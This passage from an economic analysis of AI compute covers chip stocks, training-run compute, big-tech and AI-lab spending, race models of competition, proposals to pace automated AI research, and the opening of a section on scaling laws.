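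The counts cover chips that makers have delivered, which may not be running yet. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference as long as recent sales make up most of the total.

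### Sales and the installed stock

The stock of installed chips can grow at a different rate from quarterly chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If yearly sales now grew 2.5-fold each year, the stock would grow 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second, approaching the growth rate of sales. If sales stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in the first year, then by 40 percent, then by 29 percent.

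The difference matters for the 3.3-fold growth in capacity that Cunningham and colleagues use. Epoch AI published that estimate in January 2026 as the growth of total computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But it fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022, so the estimate measures growth in sales rather than in total capacity. The interval reflects only how far individual quarters differ from the trend, not uncertainty about chip prices. The period also includes 2023, when, after the release of ChatGPT, quarterly sales grew about sixfold a year.

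The newest growth figure for the stock itself appears to be Li's, at 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Doubling each year is therefore a cautious estimate of recent growth, and 3.3-fold is probably too high for the present.

Growth in chip sales has slowed since the surge, with the doubling time rising from under five months in 2023 to about nine months since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. A revenue loop has therefore not yet made the supply of chips accelerate, though this doesn't rule out a strong loop, since firms may want more chips than factories can make.

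### The largest data centres

More computing power at a single site makes larger training runs easier. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Its successor, Colossus 2, had an estimated 1.5 million by November 2026. That is a fifteenfold rise in 26 months, which fits the seven-month doubling in the table.

The electrical power of the largest site has doubled more slowly, every ten months. The difference between the two rates implies that calculation per watt has improved by about 40 percent a year, probably mostly because of more efficient chips.

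A longer series shows slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and reports that computing performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The seven-month doubling time comes from less than two years of data and depends on a handful of record-breaking sites, so it is weak evidence that growth has sped up.

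In Epoch AI's list, the record for the largest data centre moved from one site to another six times between June 2025 and May 2026, among sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This is some evidence of rivalry, but companies that build large sites in stages would overtake one another like this even if none of them cared about being first. Epoch AI finds the sites from satellite images and permits, and its data covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, so it could have missed a larger site.

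### Training runs, from AlexNet to Grok 4

*AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in 2018, describes two basic methods for estimating training compute. The first multiplies the number of operations needed to process each training example by the number of examples processed. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of that peak they are likely to reach, which OpenAI usually took to be a third. OpenAI applied both to AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012 that trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The first method gives $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP and the second gives $5 \times 10^{17}$. The methods don't always agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

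OpenAI found that training compute for the largest systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. A later addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012. Epoch AI has since assembled a longer record of notable AI systems, in which compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months since, according to the website Human Progress.

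The computing power used in the largest training runs did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero took about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is about 3,300 times as much after nearly eight years, or less than threefold growth a year.

From AlexNet to Grok 4, however, training compute rose a billionfold in 13 years, or about fivefold a year. The difference is due to AlphaGo Zero, which used roughly a hundred times as much compute as steady fivefold growth from AlexNet would have given by 2017. A trend that starts or ends with such an outlier is misleading. Epoch AI's current estimate is less sensitive to any single system because it follows the five largest language models at any time. It puts growth since 2020 at 5 times a year, with a 90 percent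 interval of 4 to 6.

### Why training compute can outgrow the world's chips

Training compute for one model has been growing twice as fast each year as the computing power of the world's chips. This is possible because one model uses only a small share of those chips. A company can increase that share by using more of its chips for a single run or by running them for longer. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most computing power for neural networks went to running trained models, which left plenty to redirect to training.

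By a rough estimate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do the operations for Grok 4's training in about 11 hours if they all ran at a third of their peak speed. A run of that size lasting 100 days would therefore occupy about 0.4 percent of them. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and the stock of chips 2.5-fold, that share would double every year and reach 100 percent in about eight years. Companies would run short of chips much earlier, because they also need them to serve customers and run experiments.

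The same limit applies to whole companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total AI compute. Epoch AI imagines two leading firms that together have 20 percent of that total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total. How soon they reach that point depends on whether chip production speeds up, which requires money and factories.

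### How much of the growth is money

Compute grows when buyers spend more on chips and when each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing the growth of chip sales by this figure gives the growth in spending:

$$\frac{2.5}{1.49} \approx 1.7.$$

Spending has therefore grown by about 70 percent a year, the same rate Epoch AI finds for capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add, higher spending accounts for about 56 percent of the growth in chip sales and better value for the other 44 percent.

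If spending stopped growing and prices kept improving at the same rate, the computing power sold each year would double only every 1.7 years. Growth in the installed stock would slow more gradually. Starting from the 2025 figures, the stock would still double in the first year, then grow 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

The split is approximate, partly because the 2.5-fold growth in sales is measured from 2024 and the 49 percent from 2023. Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so the sixfold growth of 2023 came almost entirely from extra spending. In an earlier calculation, Epoch AI used a long-run improvement of about 30 percent a year, which would put the growth in spending at 1.9-fold.

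Not all of the 49 percent is technical progress either. A cut in Nvidia's profit margin would raise performance per dollar even if the chips stayed the same. A shift towards Google's TPUs could also raise it, because Epoch AI prices those at what Google pays its suppliers.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so the price that matters to them is the rental price. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and thought the two companies' own demand was the most likely cause. Rental prices rose even though chips were becoming better value to buy. The single-firm version of the revenue loop leaves out such price rises.

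Spending explains a larger share of the growth in individual training runs. Epoch AI finds that their cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while their compute has grown fivefold. On the same logarithmic scale, spending accounts for almost four-fifths of the increase. Without larger budgets, training compute would have grown only about 1.4-fold a year.

### Capacity to run AI agents

Li's figure for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, is much higher than the figure for computing power in general. Li uses the same chip sales for both figures but measures a chip's performance differently.

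A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and a record of the text so far from memory. Agents use memory heavily because they keep long histories of their own work. Large models also run on many chips at once, which have to exchange data. Chips can therefore spend much of their time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the wait. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

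On this index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, about 1.8 times the growth implied by the chips' peak speed alone, because newer chips improved agent performance more than peak speed. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

For the software loop, this is arguably a better measure than H100-equivalents, because it is closer to the number of AI researchers the world's chips could run. Customers use much of the same capacity, so it doesn't measure how many are actually running. Demand may also be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute soon if current trends continue, especially for the long-context work that agents do.

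### Who uses the compute

Five companies lead in AI development, but they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
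| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest probably serve smaller AI developers, open models, and the systems that choose advertisements and social-media posts, among other uses. Meta uses its own chips partly for such systems. The compute is more concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

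OpenAI's figure is among the better supported, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

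Anthropic's figure is less reliable. It depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, or capacity growth concentrated late in the year, could explain the gap.

### Training, experiments and customers

Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a small part of research spending. They account for an even smaller share of total compute spending, which also includes serving customers. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about a quarter of its 2024 compute spending on serving customers, 7 percent on the final training runs of released models, and the remaining two-thirds on experiments and other research.

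This estimate involves some guesswork. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure included only the part of the cost that the company charged to that year's accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, so it doubled the figure. Without the doubling, final runs would account for about 12 percent of research and training spending rather than 10, and experiments and other research would still account for most of it.

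In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research, including training. Applying each year's split to OpenAI's year-end capacity suggests that its research compute roughly tripled, while its compute for customers grew more than eightfold. The growth of a company's total compute can therefore overstate the growth of its experimental compute, which matters more to the software loop. The published split also doesn't list AI agents that do research separately, so it doesn't show how much of the research compute they already use.

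### The missing training runs

Public information is scarcest on recent training runs. Epoch AI notes that it has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, and Grok 4 was still the largest run it could identify in 2026. The trend of fivefold yearly growth may describe an earlier period. Epoch AI says training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At fivefold a year, that increase would take 5.7 years, which would end the trend around late 2025.

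If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by November 2026. Colossus 2 could perform twice that many operations in 100 days at a third of its peak speed, but at a tenth it would fall short of the trend. The lower figure may be more realistic for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The model has to generate its own attempts, which uses chips less efficiently, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for this kind of training.

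Enough chips therefore exist for a training run much larger than Grok 4's, but outsiders can't tell whether any company has done one. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which is a reason not to assume that one has.

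## Company accounts: does competition drive the spending?

Companies publish much more about their spending than about their training runs. Their accounts record how much they pay for compute and where the money comes from. The accounts don't record motives, so it helps to first work out how firms in a race would spend.

### How a race raises spending

Economists model a research race as a contest in which only the first firm to succeed wins the prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury assumed that each firm pays for its whole project at the start, and that a bigger budget gives it a better chance of success each year. In his model, each firm spends less when another firm enters, because it has a smaller chance of earning its money back. Success still tends to come sooner, since more firms are trying.

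In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in Loury's model, so that firms pay as they go and stop once somebody wins. An extra rival then makes each firm spend more, because the race will probably be shorter, which lowers the total cost of spending at a high rate, and because a slow firm is more likely to lose. AI firms spend in both ways. Building a data centre resembles Loury's upfront payment, while renting chips by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost.

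A simpler model, the Tullock contest (after the economist Gordon Tullock), gives a figure for total spending. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the contestants spend. If firm $i$ spends $x_i$, all firms together spend $X$, and the prize is worth $V$, the firm's expected profit is

$$V\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i.$$

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when $V(X - x_i)/X^2 = 1$. With $n$ equal firms, $x_i = X/n$, and total spending is

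$$X = \frac{(n-1)V}{n}.$$

Two firms each spend 25 percent of the prize, or half of it in total. Five firms each spend only 16 percent, but their total is 80 percent. Total spending never exceeds the prize, however many firms enter, so extra rivals can at most double the two-firm total. Rivalry can explain why spending is high, but spending can keep growing every year only if the expected prize grows too.

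The prize in this model is the difference between winning and losing, so it includes any existing business that a loser would lose to the winner. Suppose each of two firms would gain $300 billion by winning and lose $200 billion if the other won. The prize is then $500 billion, and each firm spends $125 billion for an even chance of winning. On average, each is $75 billion worse off than if the race had never started. A firm that dropped out would do worse, because it would lose the full $200 billion.

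### What the largest firms spend

The biggest buyers are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. They spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, an article by Tom's Hardware. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. He also tracks what the companies expect to spend over the whole of 2026:

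| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald's comparison with 2024 implies that the four spent about $250 billion that year, so their spending has nearly tripled in two years. The number of serious contenders has hardly changed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to afford a cutting-edge model. In the contest model, spending stays flat if the prize and the number of rivals don't change, so the companies must now expect a much larger prize.

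AI firms had some reason to expect a larger prize. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $4 billion in 2024 and $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Competition leads firms to spend a certain share of the prize they expect. If the expected prize doubles, spending doubles too, whether two firms or five are competing.

All four companies raised their forecasts between January and July. They could have been matching one another or responding separately to the same rise in demand. Microsoft has made the only cut since then, lowering its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

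Long-term commitments are larger than the yearly budgets. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of commitments by the four companies and Oracle. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

The Wall Street Journal reached a similar total in August for a different group of nine companies that includes chipmakers. In *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元*, 董 breaks this total into about $1.2 trillion of leases that haven't started and $1.9 trillion of purchase orders. Accounting rules keep both off the balance sheet until the lease starts or the goods arrive. The Journal's total probably counts some money twice, since a cloud company's order from Nvidia leads Nvidia to place orders with its own suppliers.

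### The laboratories' contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their part in the competition appears in contracts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares two OpenAI plans for spending up to 2030. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion, but a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal listed $856 billion. Stan cautions that the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure.

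Anthropic's commitments add up to $895.4 billion, a broader total than the $567 billion that Forlini took from the first version of its filing. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Much of this money will go to the cloud companies, whose own commitments pay for the data centres, so adding the two sets of figures would count many of the same chips twice.

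Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, notes that in late 2025 Anthropic was telling investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By September 2026, journalists had counted deals worth up to $517 billion, though over a longer period. The larger commitments followed a steep rise in Anthropic's revenue, as one would expect if a growing prize drives the spending.

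Most of these payments are hard to get out of. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that at an earlier stage of the filing, when the total was $518 billion, Anthropic could not cancel about 80 percent of it or had to pay regardless of use. This is close to Loury's assumption that firms commit their money at the start. As Lee and Wilde would predict, Anthropic also rents extra chips at short notice, and it spent $5 billion this way in a single quarter.

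Neither model allows a loser to sell its equipment to the winner, but this has happened. SpaceXAI couldn't make full use of its Colossus 1 data centre and let Anthropic take it over. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. A market for used capacity makes racing less risky, which encourages firms to spend more. If firms could recover half of what they spent, total spending in the Tullock contest would double, and two firms would together spend as much as the prize is worth.

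### The reasons executives give

Executives have told investors that they fear building too little. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". A week later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said, "I'd rather risk building capacity before it is needed rather than too late."

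Both men also gave other reasons. Pichai said Alphabet could use spare infrastructure across its other products, which is an argument about the infrastructure's value in other uses more than about rivalry. Zuckerberg mentioned how long new data centres take to build, which would matter even to a monopolist facing uncertain demand. Both were also talking to shareholders who worried about the cost, so each had an incentive to make the spending sound prudent.

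Anthropic links its spending to competition more directly in its filing. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, quotes the company's reasons for building its own data centres, which include the need to "secure access to compute at the scale necessary for frontier model development". Anthropic also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute but also sell their own AI.

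### Whether revenue pays for the compute

The large companies' *free cash flow*, the cash from their operations minus their capital expenditure, has fallen sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, it was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). AI wasn't the only cause, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine and was building up stocks of its TPU chips for sale.

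Together, the four companies' operations generated about $26 billion less cash than the $210 billion the companies spent on capital expenditure. Operations therefore covered nearly nine-tenths of the spending, although the companies define these terms a little differently. Most of the cash came from older businesses such as search advertising, online shopping and office software. The cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had revenue of about $110 billion that quarter, before running costs, while the three companies' capital expenditure was about $175 billion. Much of that cloud revenue is unrelated to AI. Profits from search and shopping, like investors' money, come from outside the revenue loop, except where AI has improved those businesses. At Meta, for example, better algorithms have already increased advertising revenue.

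A data centre can be a good investment even while its owner's cash flow is negative, because it earns its money over several years. Suppose a dollar's worth of chips earns 40 cents a year, after running costs, for five years, doubling the owner's money. If the owner's spending grows by 78 percent a year, the four companies' rate in 2026, this year's earnings from all its chips cover only 48 percent of this year's purchases, and someone else has to supply the rest.

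A firm that reinvests all its earnings can increase its spending only as fast as its yearly rate of return. In the example, the return is 29 percent, so the firm can finance spending growth of at most 29 percent a year by itself. Financing 78 percent growth would require a 78 percent yearly return on AI. Doubling computing power each year would require a return of only 34 percent, because a dollar buys about 49 percent more computing power every year and spending would have to grow by just 34 percent to make up the difference. The companies' accounts mix AI with other business too thoroughly for outsiders to calculate the actual return.

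OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to audited documents reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Comparing revenue with operating costs leaves out large accounting charges, such as those Anthropic records when its own value rises and its convertible debt becomes worth more as a result.

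| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38 percent |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $23.5 billion | 43 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36 percent |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96 percent |

Anthropic's revenue went from covering about a third of its costs to covering nearly all of them. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew about twelvefold and its spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fivefold, so each dollar of that spending came with about two and a half times as much revenue as a year before. A strong revenue loop would produce this pattern, but better algorithms and customers won from rivals also contributed.

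The latest quarter was less favourable. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that revenue grew 47 percent on the previous quarter, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Anthropic's operating margin, leaving out stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent, so costs on the same basis grew by about 54 percent. The main reason was the $5 billion of short-term compute. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Such premiums weaken the revenue loop because the same revenue buys less compute.

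Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are less extreme than they seem from the total. The $69.8 billion due in the first year is about equal to its revenue in the third quarter at an annual rate, $68 billion. After that, payments average about $116 billion a year. If compute remained a little over half of its costs, Anthropic would need revenue of more than $200 billion a year to break even, about three times the current rate. Its revenue grew much faster than that in the past year, but the company warns investors in its filing not to expect comparable growth.

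OpenAI still depends heavily on outside money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the company's 2026 cash outflow about 80 percent above its earlier forecast. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, adds that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, so investors' money, including cash from earlier funding rounds, is paying for roughly 56 percent of its spending. For 2027 the company forecasts revenue of $105 billion and an outflow of $40 billion, which would cut that share to about 28 percent. The extra revenue would then pay for all of the growth in spending. But this depends on revenue tripling in a year, and OpenAI's earlier cash forecast for 2026 was far too optimistic.

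### Suppliers and lenders

Some of the money circulates between AI laboratories and the cloud companies that invest in them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. That is more than OpenAI's customers paid it all year, so part of what Microsoft received must have come from OpenAI's investors. Amazon and Google likewise invest in Anthropic and sell it compute. Fast-growing cloud revenue is weaker evidence that AI pays for itself than it appears, because some of that revenue began as investment in the laboratories.

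Chip suppliers also help finance the spending. Anthropic's commitments included about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which has tried to borrow $60 billion to finance its chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions another arrangement, a chip lease of about $36 billion that stays off the balance sheet. Nvidia, Broadcom and other companies have also guaranteed about $70 billion of financing for their customers. Under these guarantees, the chipmaker pays lenders the difference if the equipment's value falls below a certain level.

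These arrangements make an AI company's own cash flow look healthier than that of the project as a whole. OpenAI's planned compute spending rose between its forecasts, yet its expected cash outflow for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI would still have to pay for the capacity later, through rent.

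AI revenue does not currently pay for the industry's rate of growth, so the revenue loop is not self-sustaining. Anthropic's sales nearly cover its current costs, but OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs, and three of the four big buyers spend more cash than all their businesses bring in. Investors may still be responding to better AI, in which case their funding is partly a product of the loop. Anthropic, whose revenue grew faster, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), and more than $100 billion by Dina's later count. OpenAI, whose revenue grew less, has struggled to complete a $20 billion round. Investment seems to have followed revenue growth, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

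### Price cuts and fast followers

Competition can also reduce the revenue available to AI firms by pushing down prices. Anthropic told investors that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices cost it about a tenth of what it would otherwise have gained. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may explain some of the reductions, though firms also lower prices when their costs fall.

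Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a laboratory can charge a premium. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one about six months behind. These figures come from benchmark scores, which may understate the gap. Second Thoughts argued earlier in the year that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and put the practical gap at around eight months.

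The size of the prize depends a good deal on how long a laboratory's lead lasts. Suppose a laboratory releases a major model every six months and earns $5 billion a month above running costs for as long as no similar model is free. With an eight-month lead, it earns this all year, or $60 billion. With a three-month lead, it earns this for only half the year, or $30 billion, and two equal rivals competing for that smaller prize would spend half as much. Fast followers therefore reduce the amount worth spending, although they also make it more dangerous to stop.

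So far, followers have not taken much of the leaders' revenue. Second Thoughts points to Chinese companies that charge far less than American ones but win few customers, and argues that an eight-month lag makes a product uncompetitive. A shortage of chips also protects the leaders, because customers need compute even to run a free model. That protection may be weakening. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, after prices had risen earlier in the year.

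### Demand, cheap money and governments

Even a firm with no rivals might be building data centres quickly, because customers want much more AI. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39 percent from a year earlier at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google. Microsoft also had $677 billion of signed business contracts still to fulfil, up 73 percent. Customers that Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it. Second Thoughts attributes much of the growth in demand to agents, and reports that suppliers have had to tighten usage limits.

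Customer demand and competition are hard to separate as causes of the spending because AI labs are among the cloud companies' largest customers. Amazon plans to spend more than any other company, and Klein notes that it has chosen to focus on selling computing capacity. Its spending therefore looks like a response to orders, but some of the largest orders come from Anthropic, which is buying compute to stay ahead of OpenAI.

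Meta is a better test, since it sells little computing power to others. It plans to spend $135–145 billion this year. The returns so far come mostly from more effective advertising, which may justify part of the spending. The rest pays for research on future models, though Second Thoughts judges that Meta has never reached the frontier. Customers' orders can't explain the research spending, but fear of missing the next important technology could. The unused capacity at Colossus 1 also looks more like a result of competition than of demand.

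Cheap capital made the boom easier, but it doesn't explain why companies kept to their plans when investors became less generous. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent the day after its October results, and Amazon's fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading. Yet the four companies' combined forecast for 2026 barely changed, and Amazon said it would spend significantly more in 2027. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from the major credit agencies. The steady plans are only weak evidence that something besides cheap capital drives the spending, because companies with contracts they can't cancel will keep spending for some time whatever capital costs.

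Governments play a smaller part in American spending. US tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, and many states exempt data centres from sales tax. These rules make each chip cheaper, but a fixed discount can't explain spending that grows by three-quarters in a year. Export controls may matter more, because they limit Chinese firms' access to advanced chips and so protect the returns American firms are competing for. State backing is more important in China, where companies have less access to private capital.

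Demand is probably the main reason spending keeps growing, since it increases the expected payoff. Competition helps explain why firms spend so much of that payoff in advance and make such long commitments.

### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

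In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait would add two or three months to the software loop's generation time. Amodei opposes a general pause.

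The calls fit the earlier example, in which each of two firms spends $125 billion and expects to lose $75 billion. If both cut their spending to $25 billion, each would still have an even chance of winning and would be $100 billion better off. But if only one did, its chance of winning would fall to one in six and its expected loss would grow to about $142 billion. A company in that position would want a rule that binds everyone and wouldn't slow down alone.

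David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has a different explanation. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Compulsory testing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a rule that slows every company can keep the leaders ahead. Both explanations can be true, because a company that feels pressure from rivals has more reason to want rules that restrain them.

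Self-protection alone does not easily explain some details. The leading open-weight model is Chinese and only about three months behind the best American one, so a US law that made only American laboratories wait 60 to 90 days could erase most of their lead. The employees' letter is also stronger evidence of real concern than a chief executive's essay, though many employees own shares in their companies.

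The calls are about the pace of automated research and the dangers of powerful AI, and they don't propose buying fewer chips. Anthropic kept adding to its orders after September. Its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in its 26 October filing to $121.3 billion in the version it filed a week later.

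## Scaling studies: what a doubling of compute buys

Companies commit these sums because they expect more compute to produce better models. The evidence for this began with *scaling laws*, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes. The usual form is

$$L = L_{\min} + a\,T^{-\alpha},$$

where $T$ is training compute and $L$ is the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. $L_{\min}$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable.

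Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.093 on small models, and other groups have found values up to about 0.15. In this range, a doubling of compute removes 6 to 10 percent of the loss above the minimum. Each further doubling removes the same percentage of what remains, so the absolute reduction gets smaller.

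In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most additional compute should go into making models larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Kaplan's team was wrong partly because it extrapolated from small models.

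Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for a customer or a researcher, and benchmarks have a different problem. A hard benchmark can't separate weak models, which all score near zero, and an easy one can't separate strong models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that

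$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\big(s_b(c_m - d_b)\big).$$

Here $c_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $s_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted all these values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets analysts compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The published index uses a Bayesian version of the method, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

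### The yearly sum

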